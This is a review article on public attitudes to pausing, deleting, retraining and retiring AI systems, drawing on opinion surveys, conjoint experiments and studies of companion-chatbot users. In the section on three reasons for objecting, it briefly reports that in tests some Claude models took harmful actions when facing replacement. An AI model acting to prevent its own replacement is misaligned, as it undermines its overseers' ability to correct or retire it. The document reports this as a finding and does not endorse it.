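# Public Attitudes to Shutting Down, Deleting and Retraining AI: Evidence from Surveys and Experiments

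## What it means to shut down an AI, and how attitudes to it are measured

Public attitudes to shutting down artificial intelligence (AI) are people's judgements about whether it is acceptable to stop, erase, alter or withdraw an AI system. These judgements can be about convenience or safety, but they can also be about the AI itself, since a person may think that deleting a chatbot wrongs it. Researchers have studied these attitudes through opinion surveys, laboratory experiments and studies of people whose favourite chatbot disappeared. Most of the surveys asked about "harming" an AI or granting it "rights", and few asked about switching one off, so what the answers show depends heavily on how respondents understood the questions.

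### What there is to shut down

A modern chatbot runs on a trained model, which consists mostly of weights. The *Glossary* from NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. Developers train the model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers using large amounts of data, then store them in files. The model can't answer anyone until a company loads the weights onto computers and runs them. The company runs many copies at once so that many people can talk to the same model.

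Talking to a copy of a model does not change its weights. The blog essay *Model weight preservation* explains that whatever a model picks up during a chat is held in the text of the conversation and in temporary states of the computation. A chatbot seems to know its user because the system feeds it the stored conversation history, along with any saved notes or character description. An AI companion (a chatbot for friendship, romance or emotional support) therefore consists of weights shared by all users and text specific to one user.

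Philosophers disagree about which of these things, if any, could be somebody. Goldstein and Lederman (2025), in *Claude's Right to Die?*, favour the instance, which begins when a user opens a conversation, because two instances of one model share no information, can compete with each other and can behave quite differently. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also rejects the abstract model and the hardware, in favour of a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes five things a model's "I" could refer to (weights, instance, model family, goal or preference), each with its own criteria for ceasing to exist. For example, an "I" that refers to the weights ceases to exist when every copy of them is erased, while one that refers to the model family continues in a successor.

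Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, closely read about 800 posts from forums for people with AI companions and found that many writers distinguished the companion from the model and from the company running it. One user, who had moved a companion to a service called Kindroid, wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." For that user, losing the model need not mean losing the companion, but wiping the companion's memory might.

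### Pausing, deletion, retraining and retirement

Pausing means stopping an AI system from running while keeping everything needed to restart it, so the system loses only time. People compare it to sleep. Goldstein and Lederman say that a paused conversation is in many cases more like dreamless sleep than death, but that if nobody ever resumes it, the pause was the end. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) compare resumption to waking from a coma, although they are writing about emulated human brains, not chatbots. On either comparison, the significance of a pause depends on whether the system is later resumed, which a survey question may not mention.

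Deletion destroys the stored model, or the memory that makes one AI character distinct, so that nobody can restore it, and it is therefore compared to death. Destroying the weights takes a model away from everyone, while destroying a memory takes one character from one person and leaves the model running. Either can be less final than it sounds. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Users can also save a character's persona. Banks questioned 58 users of the companion app Soulmate around the time it closed. Most described the loss as a death, metaphorical or literal, and most coped by saving the persona to recreate it on another platform. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found users who spoke of "reincarnation", and concluded that the word "death" did not reliably show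 whether a writer thought the loss was permanent.

Retraining, called "reprogramming" in older surveys, changes a model's behaviour or character by further training. A model still runs afterwards under the same name, but its weights (the numbers inside it) have changed. The old character is gone unless the developer kept the earlier weights. Developers can keep them, and NTIA lists weights from intermediate checkpoints (snapshots taken during training) and fine-tuned weights as separate types. Retraining is usually compared to brainwashing, or among companion users to lobotomy, a word some of them used when the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay in February 2023. Both comparisons imply that somebody's mind has been violated, though "schooling" would describe the same technical operation equally well. *Model weight preservation* reserves "brainwashing" for instilling beliefs by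 bypassing or manipulating a system's capacity to reason, and allows that some changes to the weights might serve an AI's interests better than preserving them exactly.

Model retirement is a company's withdrawal of a model from use, whether or not it keeps a stored copy. The word suggests an employee who has stopped working but is still alive, and sometimes that is about right. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, so it was not switched off. Other retirements end all public access. Users attached to a withdrawn model, as many were to OpenAI's GPT-4o,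 then cannot use it unless the company runs it again, even if the weights are stored.

The difference between pausing and deleting matters most in an emergency shutdown, when a developer or government quickly stops AI systems that are causing or threatening serious harm. Stopping every running copy leaves the weights intact. Olle Häggström, quoted in *Model weight preservation*, argues that keeping them could be reckless if the danger is severe enough, since an outsider might steal them or the AI might copy itself to other computers. Bostrom and Shulman see a benefit in keeping copies of early AIs, because society could take its safety measures now and compensate the AIs later if it owed them anything. Deletion rules out compensating them later, so someone who would accept an emergency pause might oppose an emergency deletion.

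### Halting development and switching off a system

Polls about "pausing AI" usually measure whether people think companies should stop building more powerful systems. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, in which 69.1% of respondents in 2023 supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Such a pause would not require shutting down any existing chatbot, and nothing in the question prompted respondents to consider whether a chatbot would mind being shut down.

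If someone believes that a sentient AI, one able to have feelings such as pleasure and pain, would probably suffer, they have a reason to support a ban on building one. The same belief may also be a reason to object to erasing such an AI once it exists, just as a person can oppose breeding an animal for a cruel purpose and still care whether it is killed. Support for a ban is therefore poor evidence that someone would be willing to shut an AI down.

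### Three reasons for objecting

A person who objects to a shutdown may be thinking of the AI's own interests, the loss to its users, or the usefulness of the tool. Posts in the collection that Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied show all three concerns. One user wanted to upgrade a companion's memory because it was something "she deeply wants for her own sake". Others complained about disrupted service, with comments such as "that is annoying to me". A married man who had uninstalled his companion was grieving but did not think that the AI had lost anything. He wrote that he felt broken, although "I know she was just lines of code".

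Companies can run these reasons together as well. Anthropic lists the costs of retiring a model and mentions users who find particular models "especially useful or compelling", which covers both a preferred tool and an attachment. It lists the welfare of the models separately and calls that risk the most speculative. (It also names lost research and a safety problem: in tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.)

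Different objections to deleting an AI call for different remedies. A better product answers the complaint about losing something useful, while notice and a chance to save conversations may ease a user's grief. Neither helps the AI, if there is anyone there to help, and it is unclear whether keeping its weights would. *Model weight preservation* compares keeping the weights to preserving a dead person's DNA, since a future human with the same genes would not be that person. The essay concedes that weights, unlike DNA, encode a psychology, but replies that a psychological double in a distant galaxy would not be one's own survival either. If a survey asks only whether a company should be allowed to delete a chatbot, its results don't distinguish between these objections.

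### Mind perception and moral consideration

Moral consideration means counting a being's interests for its own sake when deciding what is right. Someone who refuses to smash a car only because it belongs to a neighbour is not giving the car moral consideration. Mind perception is how far people see a thing as having a mind. An influential survey by Gray and colleagues, covering entities that included a baby, a robot and God, found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to act and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). According to the theory that grew out of this work, people blame things they see as having agency and protect things they see as having experience.

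Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, applied the scheme to 26 entities, with 975 US participants each rating 13 of them. They measured experience by asking how much each entity could feel physical or emotional pain, and how much it could feel pleasure. ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock on this measure. But when participants rated how wrong it is to harm each entity and how it deserves to be treated, every AI in the study scored above the rock, though below an ant. The difference between the AIs and the rock may partly reflect moral consideration that does not depend on feeling, and partly respect for property, since a chatbot belongs to a company and a rock usually belongs to nobody.

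Ratings of how much AI can feel also depend on the method used. In the 2023 AIMS survey, respondents gave large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, an average of 31.9 out of 100 for having feelings. They were not given a rock or an ant to rate for comparison.

Even a high score would not show what someone thinks about shutdown. A respondent might believe that an AI can suffer and that torturing it is therefore wrong, but that pausing it painlessly does it no harm.

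### Four kinds of evidence

An opinion poll can measure attitudes to deleting a chatbot with a direct question, such as "Do you agree that deleting a chatbot that has feelings is wrong?" With a representative sample, meaning respondents chosen or weighted to match a country's population, the answers give an estimate for that country. The main weakness is that answers are sensitive to wording and setting. Anthis and colleagues found that 29.7% agreed that "re-programming" AIs without their consent is wrong, and that 45.2% agreed when the statement said "sentient" AIs, which the survey defined by "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". The added word may not explain the whole 15-point gap, because the two versions ran in separate surveys a few weeks apart, and support for a ban on sentient AI, which both surveys measured, differed by eight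 points between them. The survey that left "sentient" out of the re-programming statement also focused more on risks to humans, which may have reduced respondents' sympathy for AIs.

In a vignette study, groups of people read the same short story with one or a few details changed. Half might read: "A company deletes a chatbot to save money. How wrong is this?" The rest would also be told that the chatbot had asked the company not to delete it. Because readers are assigned to versions at random, a difference in their answers comes from the added detail. Stuart and Kneer used this design to study blame, varying whether a human, a corporation or a robot chose a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. However, a different story might give a different result, and the writer stipulates facts that people would dispute in real life.

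Conjoint experiments vary many features at once. A question might read, "Chatbot A expresses emotions and rarely cooperates with people. Chatbot B shows no emotion and always cooperates. Which would it be more wrong to delete?" Randomly combining features over many such choices lets researchers separate the effect of each one. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) gave 1,163 people 13 choices each between two "artificial beings" and asked which it would be more wrong to harm. Forced choices produce a ranking, but even a person who thinks neither being can be wronged has to pick one. The researchers also point out that "harm" might suggest kicking a robot in one case and deleting a program in another. They asked 20 further participants, who mostly understood harm broadly, as any physical or psychological damage. That is reassuring about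 the experiment, but it doesn't show what the same people would say about deletion.

The fourth kind of evidence is observed behaviour. The experimenter says "Please delete the chatbot now" and records whether the participant obeys and how long it takes, which researchers call hesitation time. In a 2007 experiment cited by Ladak and colleagues, Bartneck and colleagues found that people hesitated more before turning off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one. Observing behaviour avoids relying on what people say, which can differ from what they do. For example, people tell pollsters that they value privacy and then do little to protect it. Anthis and colleagues reply that opinions matter in their own right, because people vote on policies and often prefer rules stricter than their own habits.

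Behaviour is also hard to interpret. A participant who waits ten seconds may pity the machine, wonder whether the experimenter is serious, or worry about breaking something expensive. Outside the laboratory, researchers see only the people who choose to make their reactions public. Poonsiriwong and colleagues began with 830,448 forum posts and kept 307,717 after excluding empty posts and those that users or moderators had removed. People who lost a chatbot and did not mind had little reason to post.

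## What polls find about harming, reprogramming or ending a sentient AI

Few people believe that an AI with feelings exists, so pollsters have to ask them to imagine one to find out how they would treat it. The Sentience Institute, a US think tank that studies how people extend moral concern to animals and AIs, did this in its AIMS survey in 2021, 2023 and 2024. Other researchers have asked about legal protection, rights and duties. Hardly anyone has asked about shutdown itself, so most of the polling evidence on it comes from questions about related subjects.

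### Respect, legal rights and the AIMS survey

The first wave of the *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) polled 1,232 US adults in November and December 2021. The polling company Ipsos recruited the respondents, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They told respondents that "robots/AIs" meant intelligent entities built by humans, with or without a body, and gave robots, problem-solving programs and virtual copies of human brains as examples. Sentience, as quoted earlier, meant a capacity for positive and negative experiences. Someone who agreed that a sentient AI deserved something might therefore have been picturing a chatbot, an android from a film or a digital copy of a person.

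Respondents chose one of six levels of agreement with each statement, or "No opinion". The published percentages include everyone who agreed at least somewhat and leave out people with no opinion. In 2021, 74.91% agreed that "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect." On average, about 17% of respondents had no opinion on the statements about how to treat AIs. If the same share had no opinion on the statement about respect, roughly 62% of the whole sample agreed with it.

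In the 2023 wave, Anthis and colleagues found 71% agreement with the same statement, a fall that sampling error could explain. Only 38% supported "granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs". Many people evidently thought that a sentient AI deserved respect but should not have legal rights. Respondents commit to very little by endorsing "respect", since one can respect an opponent or a dangerous animal, whereas a legal right could be enforced in court.

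The share of people who think a sentient AI already exists has not clearly grown as chatbots have spread. It was about one in five in 2023, according to Anthis and colleagues. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of 1,099 adults from Ipsos thought one existed in late 2024, while 45% said none did and 38% were not sure. In the same survey of 1,510 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, only 11% thought one existed. The Prolific group also showed less moral concern for AIs, which matters because many studies in this field recruit there.

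The 2024 data also include a summary score for concern about how people treat sentient AIs, which averages responses to six statements about respect, physical damage, reprogramming, torture, membership of the "moral circle" and whether AI welfare is one of today's most important social issues. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means neutral or no opinion, the Ipsos sample averaged 3.98 and the Prolific sample 3.79. These averages, close to the midpoint, suggest more modest public concern than the figure for respect alone.

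### Damage, reprogramming and torture

Three AIMS statements describe things a person might do to an AI: "Physically damaging sentient robots/AIs without their consent is wrong", "Re-programming sentient robots/AIs without their consent is wrong" and "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong." None of the dozens of other items in the 2021 questionnaire is about switching an AI off, pausing it or deleting it.

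People were divided on reprogramming. In 2023, 45.2% called it wrong, which was a minority of those with an opinion and about 26 points below the figure for respect in the same wave. Opposition to torture was much firmer. Pauketat and colleagues describe Americans in the 2021 results as opposed to torturing sentient AIs, and name reprogramming without consent as a case where support for the AI was comparatively weak.

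"Torture" implies pain, usually inflicted on purpose, whereas "re-programming" could mean either wiping out a personality or correcting a fault. A respondent who pictured a software update had little reason to object. The phrase "without their consent" may also have affected answers, because some people may not think that an AI can consent. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain why they found less support for banning the use of sentient AIs for labour without consent than for banning the development of AI sentience altogether.

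Attitudes to physically damaging an AI are a poor guide to attitudes to deletion. Deleting a chatbot doesn't require breaking anything, and smashing a robot may leave its software intact on a server, so a respondent could easily condemn one and accept the other. Reprogramming is much closer to retraining, so the 45.2% figure is the best estimate in the AIMS series of how many Americans would object to retraining a sentient AI against its will. However, "reprogramming" can mean either repairing an AI or erasing its character.

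Other AIMS statements refer to a person's motive. One is about protecting sentient AIs from people who enjoy hurting them, and another is about protecting them from "vindictive or retaliatory punishment". Agreement with such statements shows that people dislike cruelty to an AI, but an ordinary shutdown, such as a company retiring a model to save money, need not be cruel.

Agreement was also lower for statements about the AI's general standing than for statements about particular acts. In 2021, 48.25% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle, and about a quarter agreed that AI welfare is one of the most important social issues in the world today. Pauketat and colleagues did not define "moral circle" or "welfare", and they acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood the terms.

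### Protections, duties and "computing rights"

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked the public and AI researchers the same questions about a wider range of protections. In May 2024 they surveyed 825 US adults from Prolific and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part, but the invitation did not mention subjective experience, so interest in it probably did not determine who replied.

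The survey defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from one's own point of view. The definition's examples included seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain, so it is broader than sentience in the AIMS survey and would cover an AI that could see but never suffer. Respondents had to assume they were confident that an AI system had subjective experience, then rate how far they agreed that it should have certain protections, rights and duties. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers rated each statement.

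| What an AI with subjective experience should have or do | US public who agreed | AI researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Receive care and protection, as pets do | 55% | 48% |
| Have the law's protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 57% |
| Receive the same respect and treatment as other people | 49% | 43% |
| Have "computing rights" | 49% | 35% |
| Have some civil and political rights | 36% | 29% |
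| Have autonomy in its programming, free from others' control | 33% | 29% |
| Answer for its actions | 77% | 74% |
| Treat all other beings well | 85% | 81% |

The figures for respect here are well below those in the AIMS survey, but the two statements differ, and treating an AI with respect is a much lower standard than treating it "the same as other people". Dreksler and colleagues also included "I don't know" answers when calculating their percentages, which lowers the figures a little.

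The published questionnaire has no item about shutdown or deletion. The closest item is on computing rights, and it gave "the right to updates and maintenance, access to energy, self-development" as examples. An AI can't run without energy, so anyone who took a right to energy literally would have reason to object even to a pause. Among the public, 49% agreed that an AI with subjective experience should have computing rights and 29% disagreed, while among researchers 35% agreed and 40% disagreed.

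However, the statement combines several things that could conflict. An update might change an AI's character, so a right to updates could amount to a right to be retrained, which is hard to reconcile with a right to self-development. Some respondents may have meant only that owners should maintain their machines. The result therefore does not show that 49% of the public opposes shutdown.

Computing rights were also the only item in this set on which the public and the researchers differed significantly after Dreksler and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers may find a right to energy and maintenance less reasonable because they routinely stop programs and replace models, but the survey did not ask for reasons. Researchers were also more likely to support legal protection from harm (57% against 48%), but this difference was not statistically significant after the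 same correction.

The statement about autonomy was that the AI should be able "to act freely and not be under the control of others", and 51% of the public and 57% of researchers disagreed. If people may keep a sentient AI under their control, it seems to follow that they may at least sometimes stop or alter it. But a respondent who wants humans to control an AI might still think that its owner should not be free to delete it.

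Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups "for their own sake", which is close to asking about moral consideration. For AI systems with subjective experience, 43% of the public agreed and 32% disagreed, and AI researchers gave nearly the same answers. About 91% of each group wanted to protect animals, and a little under half wanted to protect businesses. For AI *without* subjective experience, support fell to 22% among the public and 12% among researchers.

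People's answers therefore change a lot when they suppose that an AI has experiences, but they still support protecting it far less than they support protecting an animal. Oddly, about a fifth of the public would protect the welfare of an AI that experiences nothing. Some of them may think an AI matters for reasons other than whether it can feel, and others may not have taken in the definition.

### Cruelty, courts and responsibility

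In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) asked 1,061 US adults how far the legal system should protect the welfare of nine groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. The groups included people abroad, future generations, animals, the environment and AI that can feel pleasure or pain. Respondents wanted less protection for the sentient AI than for any other group except corporations. About a third would grant it legal personhood, or standing to bring a lawsuit, in at least some cases. That is close to the 38% who supported legal rights in the AIMS survey, although the questions were different. An AI with standing could, in principle, ask a court to stop its owner from deleting it.

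Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, asked 1,270 online participants about 11 rights that the law might one day give to AIs and robots. Participants opposed most of them but favoured protection from cruel treatment. They became more favourable towards rights in general after reading about non-human entities that already have some, or after reading corrections of common misconceptions about the idea. Since a few sentences of information shifted their opinions, they probably had not held those opinions for long or thought much about them.

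In a YouGov survey of a representative sample of 2,082 British adults on 1–4 December 2023, 53% said humans would have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat well an AI that could think and learn like a human being. The question did not mention feelings, so the result can't show how much a capacity to suffer would add. Only 15% expected people to treat an AI that could "think or feel like a human being" well, while 50% expected them to treat it poorly. YouGov did not ask what good treatment would involve, and some respondents may have thought it was compatible with switching the AI off.

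### A direct question about shutdown

For *Exploring Rights/Protections for AI*, a student project at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, Gill, Link and Wrocherinsky (2019) gave 65 fellow students five statements about conscious AI. One was "It is immoral to shut down a non-hostile conscious AI." Of the students, 27% agreed, including 12% who agreed strongly, while 51% disagreed and 22% were undecided or had no opinion.

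These percentages represent about 18 students who objected to the shutdown and 33 who did not. The researchers matched the number of respondents from each college to its share of the university's students, but they surveyed only their peers at one university. Even if they had drawn the 65 at random from all American students, the true share of objectors could be anywhere from about 16% to 38%. The survey predates the release of ChatGPT by about three years, so few of the students could have had a long, fluent conversation with a machine.

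"Shut down" could mean a pause or a permanent end, and students who assumed that someone would turn the AI back on had less reason to object. The statement also describes the AI as not hostile, so it excludes an emergency shutdown, which more students would presumably accept.

When the same students were asked whether it is "immoral to compel a conscious AI to perform work against its will", 46% agreed and 28% disagreed, so more of them objected to forced labour than to shutdown. If the victim were human, most people would consider killing worse than forced labour. The students may have thought of shutdown as a kind of sleep. They may also have been reacting to the words "against its will", since the statement about shutdown did not say what the AI wanted.

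Of the students, 23% agreed that a demonstrably conscious AI should have the same rights as humans, and 54% disagreed. Almost as many supported full human rights as objected to shutdown, so most of the objectors may have been people who would treat a conscious AI as a person. The published graphs don't show whether they were the same students.

### How someone can favour respect and accept a shutdown

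The high figures for respect and the low figure for shutdown come from different people answering different questions, so the surveys don't show how many people hold both views. A person could consistently hold both, and the surveys suggest several ways they might come to do so.

One attitude is that suffering is what matters. Lima and colleagues found support for protection from cruelty but opposition to most other rights, and the AIMS respondents were more troubled by torture than by reprogramming. Someone who cares only about an AI's pain can accept a painless shutdown. Many people think about animals this way, and the comparison with pets, which 55% of the public accepted in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, fits this attitude. It is wrong for owners to neglect a dog, but they may train it without its consent and have a vet put it down.

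Another is to think that a sentient AI matters but should remain under human authority. Most respondents in the 2021 AIMS survey agreed that "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans", and three quarters of those with an opinion said that sentient AIs deserve respect, so some respondents must hold both views. They could think of humans and AIs as they do of officers and soldiers, since officers are supposed to respect the soldiers they command. Subservience does not necessarily include being subject to deletion, but a person who thinks humans should give AIs orders will probably accept that humans can order an AI to stop.

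Accountability may have a similar effect. The public was much keener on giving AIs duties than rights, and 77% thought that an AI with subjective experience should be accountable for its actions. Dreksler and colleagues did not say what accountability would involve. A fine or a prison sentence makes little sense for a chatbot, so some respondents probably had shutdown or reprogramming in mind. For them, holding the AI responsible would justify switching it off if it did something bad.

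Sentience can also make an AI seem more threatening. In the same survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, and 14% disagreed. Asking people to imagine a sentient AI may therefore give them reasons both to protect it and to fear it. Respondents have more cause to think about the danger when they are asked about shutdown than when they are asked about respect.

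Finally, people can agree that an AI deserves respect without giving anything up. Pauketat and colleagues found that respondents who opposed torture in principle showed little willingness to join a public demonstration against the mistreatment of sentient AIs. Refusing to shut down a useful or dangerous system could require a much greater sacrifice than attending a demonstration.

### Whether answers about imaginary AIs predict anything

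These answers may not show how people would treat a real AI, because respondents were told to assume that the AI was sentient, which people would dispute in a real case. Data from Dreksler and colleagues show how large this problem is. The median member of the public would need to be 67% confident that an AI had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration, but put the chance that any such AI existed in 2024 at 5%. Most people therefore did not think that the protections they would give a sentient AI applied to any AI that existed then.

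People would also have to decide whether a particular AI was sentient, and surveys that ask respondents to assume sentience don't measure this judgment. The typical respondent gave humanity a 60% chance of being able to tell if an AI had subjective experience. When asked whose views should count in deciding, 78% of the public rated the views of technical AI experts as very or extremely important, and 48% gave the same rating to the AI's own statements about its experience. If a popular chatbot claimed to have feelings and experts denied it, people who had given identical answers about a hypothetical AI could disagree about the chatbot.

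Some respondents may not have accepted that AI could be sentient. In the 2024 Ipsos sample, 25% said that sentient AI could never be possible. AIMS lets such people answer "No opinion", but some may have answered out of politeness even though they considered the idea absurd. People also tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content, and nearly all the AIMS statements about treatment are phrased so that agreement favours the AI.

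Pauketat and colleagues reply that respondents also endorsed less generous statements, such as the one about subservience. This does little to rule out a habit of agreeing, because a person who agrees with everything would endorse those too. Stronger evidence is that agreement varied widely between statements phrased in the same direction, from about three quarters for respect to about one quarter for the importance of AI welfare. In the Vanderbilt survey, most students rejected the statement that shutdown is immoral, although a habit of agreeing would have increased the number who accepted it.

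Contrary to the objection, the question also isn't imaginary for everyone. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 17% said that a sentient AI already existed, so they believed they were answering about something real. Some people also don't demand strong evidence. A quarter of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues would give an AI some moral consideration at 40% confidence or less. If more people come to believe that AIs can feel, answers about hypothetical AIs will apply to a larger share of the population, provided that the new believers resemble those who gave the answers.

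How people rank different protections is probably a better guide to their attitudes than the percentages, which depend on wording, on who takes part and on whether researchers count those with no opinion. Lima and colleagues asked about future robots and AIs in general, and Dreksler and colleagues asked about systems with subjective experience, but both found more support for protecting AIs from mistreatment than for rights that would let them act for themselves. This agreement gives some reason to expect that, if a company shut down an AI that the public believed to be sentient, more people would object to signs of suffering than to the company having the power to shut it down.

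## Which features of an AI make people object to harming it

Experiments can vary the features people observe in an AI, such as whether it has a face, expresses emotions or cooperates, and measure how much each one changes people's judgements. Polls that ask people to assume an AI is sentient can't measure these effects. Most of the experiments have asked how wrong it would be to "harm" the AI, so their results are much better evidence of which AIs people would protect than of which acts they would object to.

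### How a conjoint experiment separates features

Real AIs often combine several features that could make people object to harming them. Jennie, a robotic puppy designed to comfort people, has a lifelike body, makes facial expressions and responds to touch. If people are reluctant to hurt Jennie, it is hard to tell which of these is the cause. A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by combining features at random. AIs that express emotions are then no more likely than the others to have a human-like body, so if people judge them differently, the difference must be due to either the emotions or chance.

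The usual measure of a feature's influence is its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the mean change in the judgement when one feature switches from one level to another, averaged over all the other features. For a choice between two AIs, the formula is:

AMCE = Σ p(r) × [P(chosen | new level, r) − P(chosen | old level, r)]

Here r is a combination of the AI's other features and all the features of the AI it is compared with. P is the probability that a participant picks this AI as the one it would be more wrong to harm, p(r) is how often r comes up, and Σ means adding up over all combinations.

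Suppose AIs differ only in whether they express emotions and whether they have a human-like body (the numbers here are invented). Participants pick an AI without such a body in 55% of its pairings if it expresses emotions and in 30% if it doesn't, a difference of 25 percentage points. For an AI with such a body, the figures are 65% and 50%, a difference of 15 points. If half of the AIs have bodies, the AMCE of expressing emotions is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 15 = 20 points.

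The 20-point average is wrong for both kinds of AI, since emotions have a larger effect for one and a smaller effect for the other. The same average could also come from a minority of participants who care a great deal about emotions or from a majority who care a little.

### The effects of 11 features

In a conjoint experiment, Ladak and colleagues showed 1,163 people pairs of AI profiles (30,238 profiles in total) and asked which AI in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The profiles drew on 11 features, but each participant saw only seven, to keep the descriptions manageable. An effect of 10 points means a feature made participants 10 percentage points more likely to pick the AI that had it.

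For most features, the levels were "Not at all", "Somewhat" and "To a great extent". The table gives the effect of each level compared with "Not at all" or, for the feature describing the AI's body, with having no body.

| Feature | "Somewhat" | "To a great extent" |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements | 11.3 | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 10.9 | 18.4 |
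| Cooperates with humans | 9.9 | 17.6 |
| Has a body | 6.6 (robot-like) | 15.9 (human-like) |
| Tries to avoid damage | 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 6.2 | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 5.5 | 9.1 |

The other two features were intelligence and purpose. Every AI was at least somewhat intelligent, and participants were 8.4 points more likely to pick one that was intelligent "to a great extent". Compared with AIs meant for companionship, they were less likely to pick those that worked for a business (by 9.9 points), provided entertainment (11.5) or served as subjects of scientific experiments (8.2). The margin of error is at most about 2.5 points either way.

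One pair in the experiment shows how these effects combine. Being 1 had a robot-like body, was a subject of experiments, cooperated a great deal, made no moral judgements and ran a somewhat complex program. Being 2 had a human-like body, provided companionship, cooperated somewhat, made some moral judgements and ran a simple program. They were equally autonomous and intelligent. Being 2 gains 11.3 points for moral judgement, 9.3 for its body and 8.2 for its purpose, but loses 7.7 for cooperating less and 5.5 for its simpler program. If the effects are additive, participants would pick Being 2 about 16 points more often than Being 1 when each appears against a range of other AIs.

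Ladak and colleagues conclude that a human-like body and "prosociality" mattered most, with prosociality covering moral judgement, cooperation, and expressing and recognising emotions. They list the body first in their summary, but it ranked fifth. It mattered less than moral judgement and expressing emotions, and was statistically level with cooperation and recognising emotions.

The researchers suggest that people see AIs as a threat and so reserve their concern for those that seem well disposed. Expressing emotions could also matter because it suggests that an AI has feelings and could suffer. Trying to avoid damage suggests this too, yet it had only about half the effect, which favours the researchers' explanation. But a machine that protects itself might also seem likely to resist its owners. Because some people think no AI can feel anything, the descriptions covered only behaviour,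 so the experiment can't settle which explanation is right.

People are not very good at predicting which features will influence their choices. In a preliminary study, participants rated the importance of 24 features, ranking language fourth and recognising emotions eighth. When other participants chose between AIs, recognising emotions had a much larger effect than language.

### AIs without bodies

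A text-only model can't have a human-like body, but it can express emotions, discuss right and wrong, and cooperate. If these effects are additive, a highly expressive chatbot would attract slightly more concern than an unexpressive android that was otherwise the same, because expressing emotions adds 22.1 points and a human-like body adds 15.9. This is only a rough guide, because an average marginal component effect (AMCE) averages over AIs with and without bodies, and emotions may matter more or less when they are expressed only in text.

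People might react differently to a model's retirement depending on which of its uses they have in mind. The same model can power both a companion app and an office assistant, and these results suggest that people would be more troubled by harm to the companion.

Bodies seemed to matter more when Ladak and colleagues asked about real AIs in their study of 26 entities. The four AIs that received the most moral concern all have bodies. Jennie scored highest, at 35.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, followed by a humanoid robot called Sophia, a four-legged industrial robot called Spot and a self-driving Tesla. ChatGPT and the two other chatbots scored lower than these but higher than the voice assistants Alexa and Siri and two game-playing programs.

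The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, scored lowest of the AIs at 18.4, so a body alone was not enough for a high score. A rock scored 11.7 and an adult human 95.4. The AIs also differed in several features at once. Jennie, for example, has a face and a comforting purpose as well as a body, so the conjoint experiment is better evidence that a body in itself makes a difference.

In the same data, moral concern was only loosely related to perceived feeling. Among the AIs, participants who rated an AI 10 points higher for capacity to feel tended to rate it 4.3 points higher for moral concern, while a rating 10 points higher for capacity to plan and act was associated with 2 more points of concern. Together these two perceptions explained only 18% of the variation in concern. A river scored high for moral concern although participants thought it felt almost nothing. A supplementary analysis suggested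 that concern for the owner's property, in the case of a Tesla for example, was unlikely to explain the results.

These participants saw only a picture and two sentences of description, and interacting with a real AI may also matter more than that. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 people played a three-round game in which they could earn a small bonus by making GPT-4o, which has no body, simulate suffering. They did so in only 1.4 rounds on average, although they generally doubted that AIs can suffer.

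### AIs that seem hostile

The least friendly AI in the conjoint experiment did not cooperate with humans or act on moral judgements at all. It would score about 41 points lower than an AI that did both to a great extent, if the two effects add together. Participants never read about an AI that attacked people, which would presumably attract even less concern.

Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment by Swiderska and Küster in which people judged robots with kind intentions to be more capable of feeling than robots with malicious or neutral intentions. Hostility may therefore reduce concern for an AI by making it seem both less deserving and less capable of suffering.

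The effect may also reach other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants read about either a human or a chatbot assistant, then rated how much moral concern that assistant and others of its kind deserved. The main result, as the subtitle puts it, was that "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". If that holds outside the laboratory, one dangerous AI could make people less willing to object when companies delete harmless ones.

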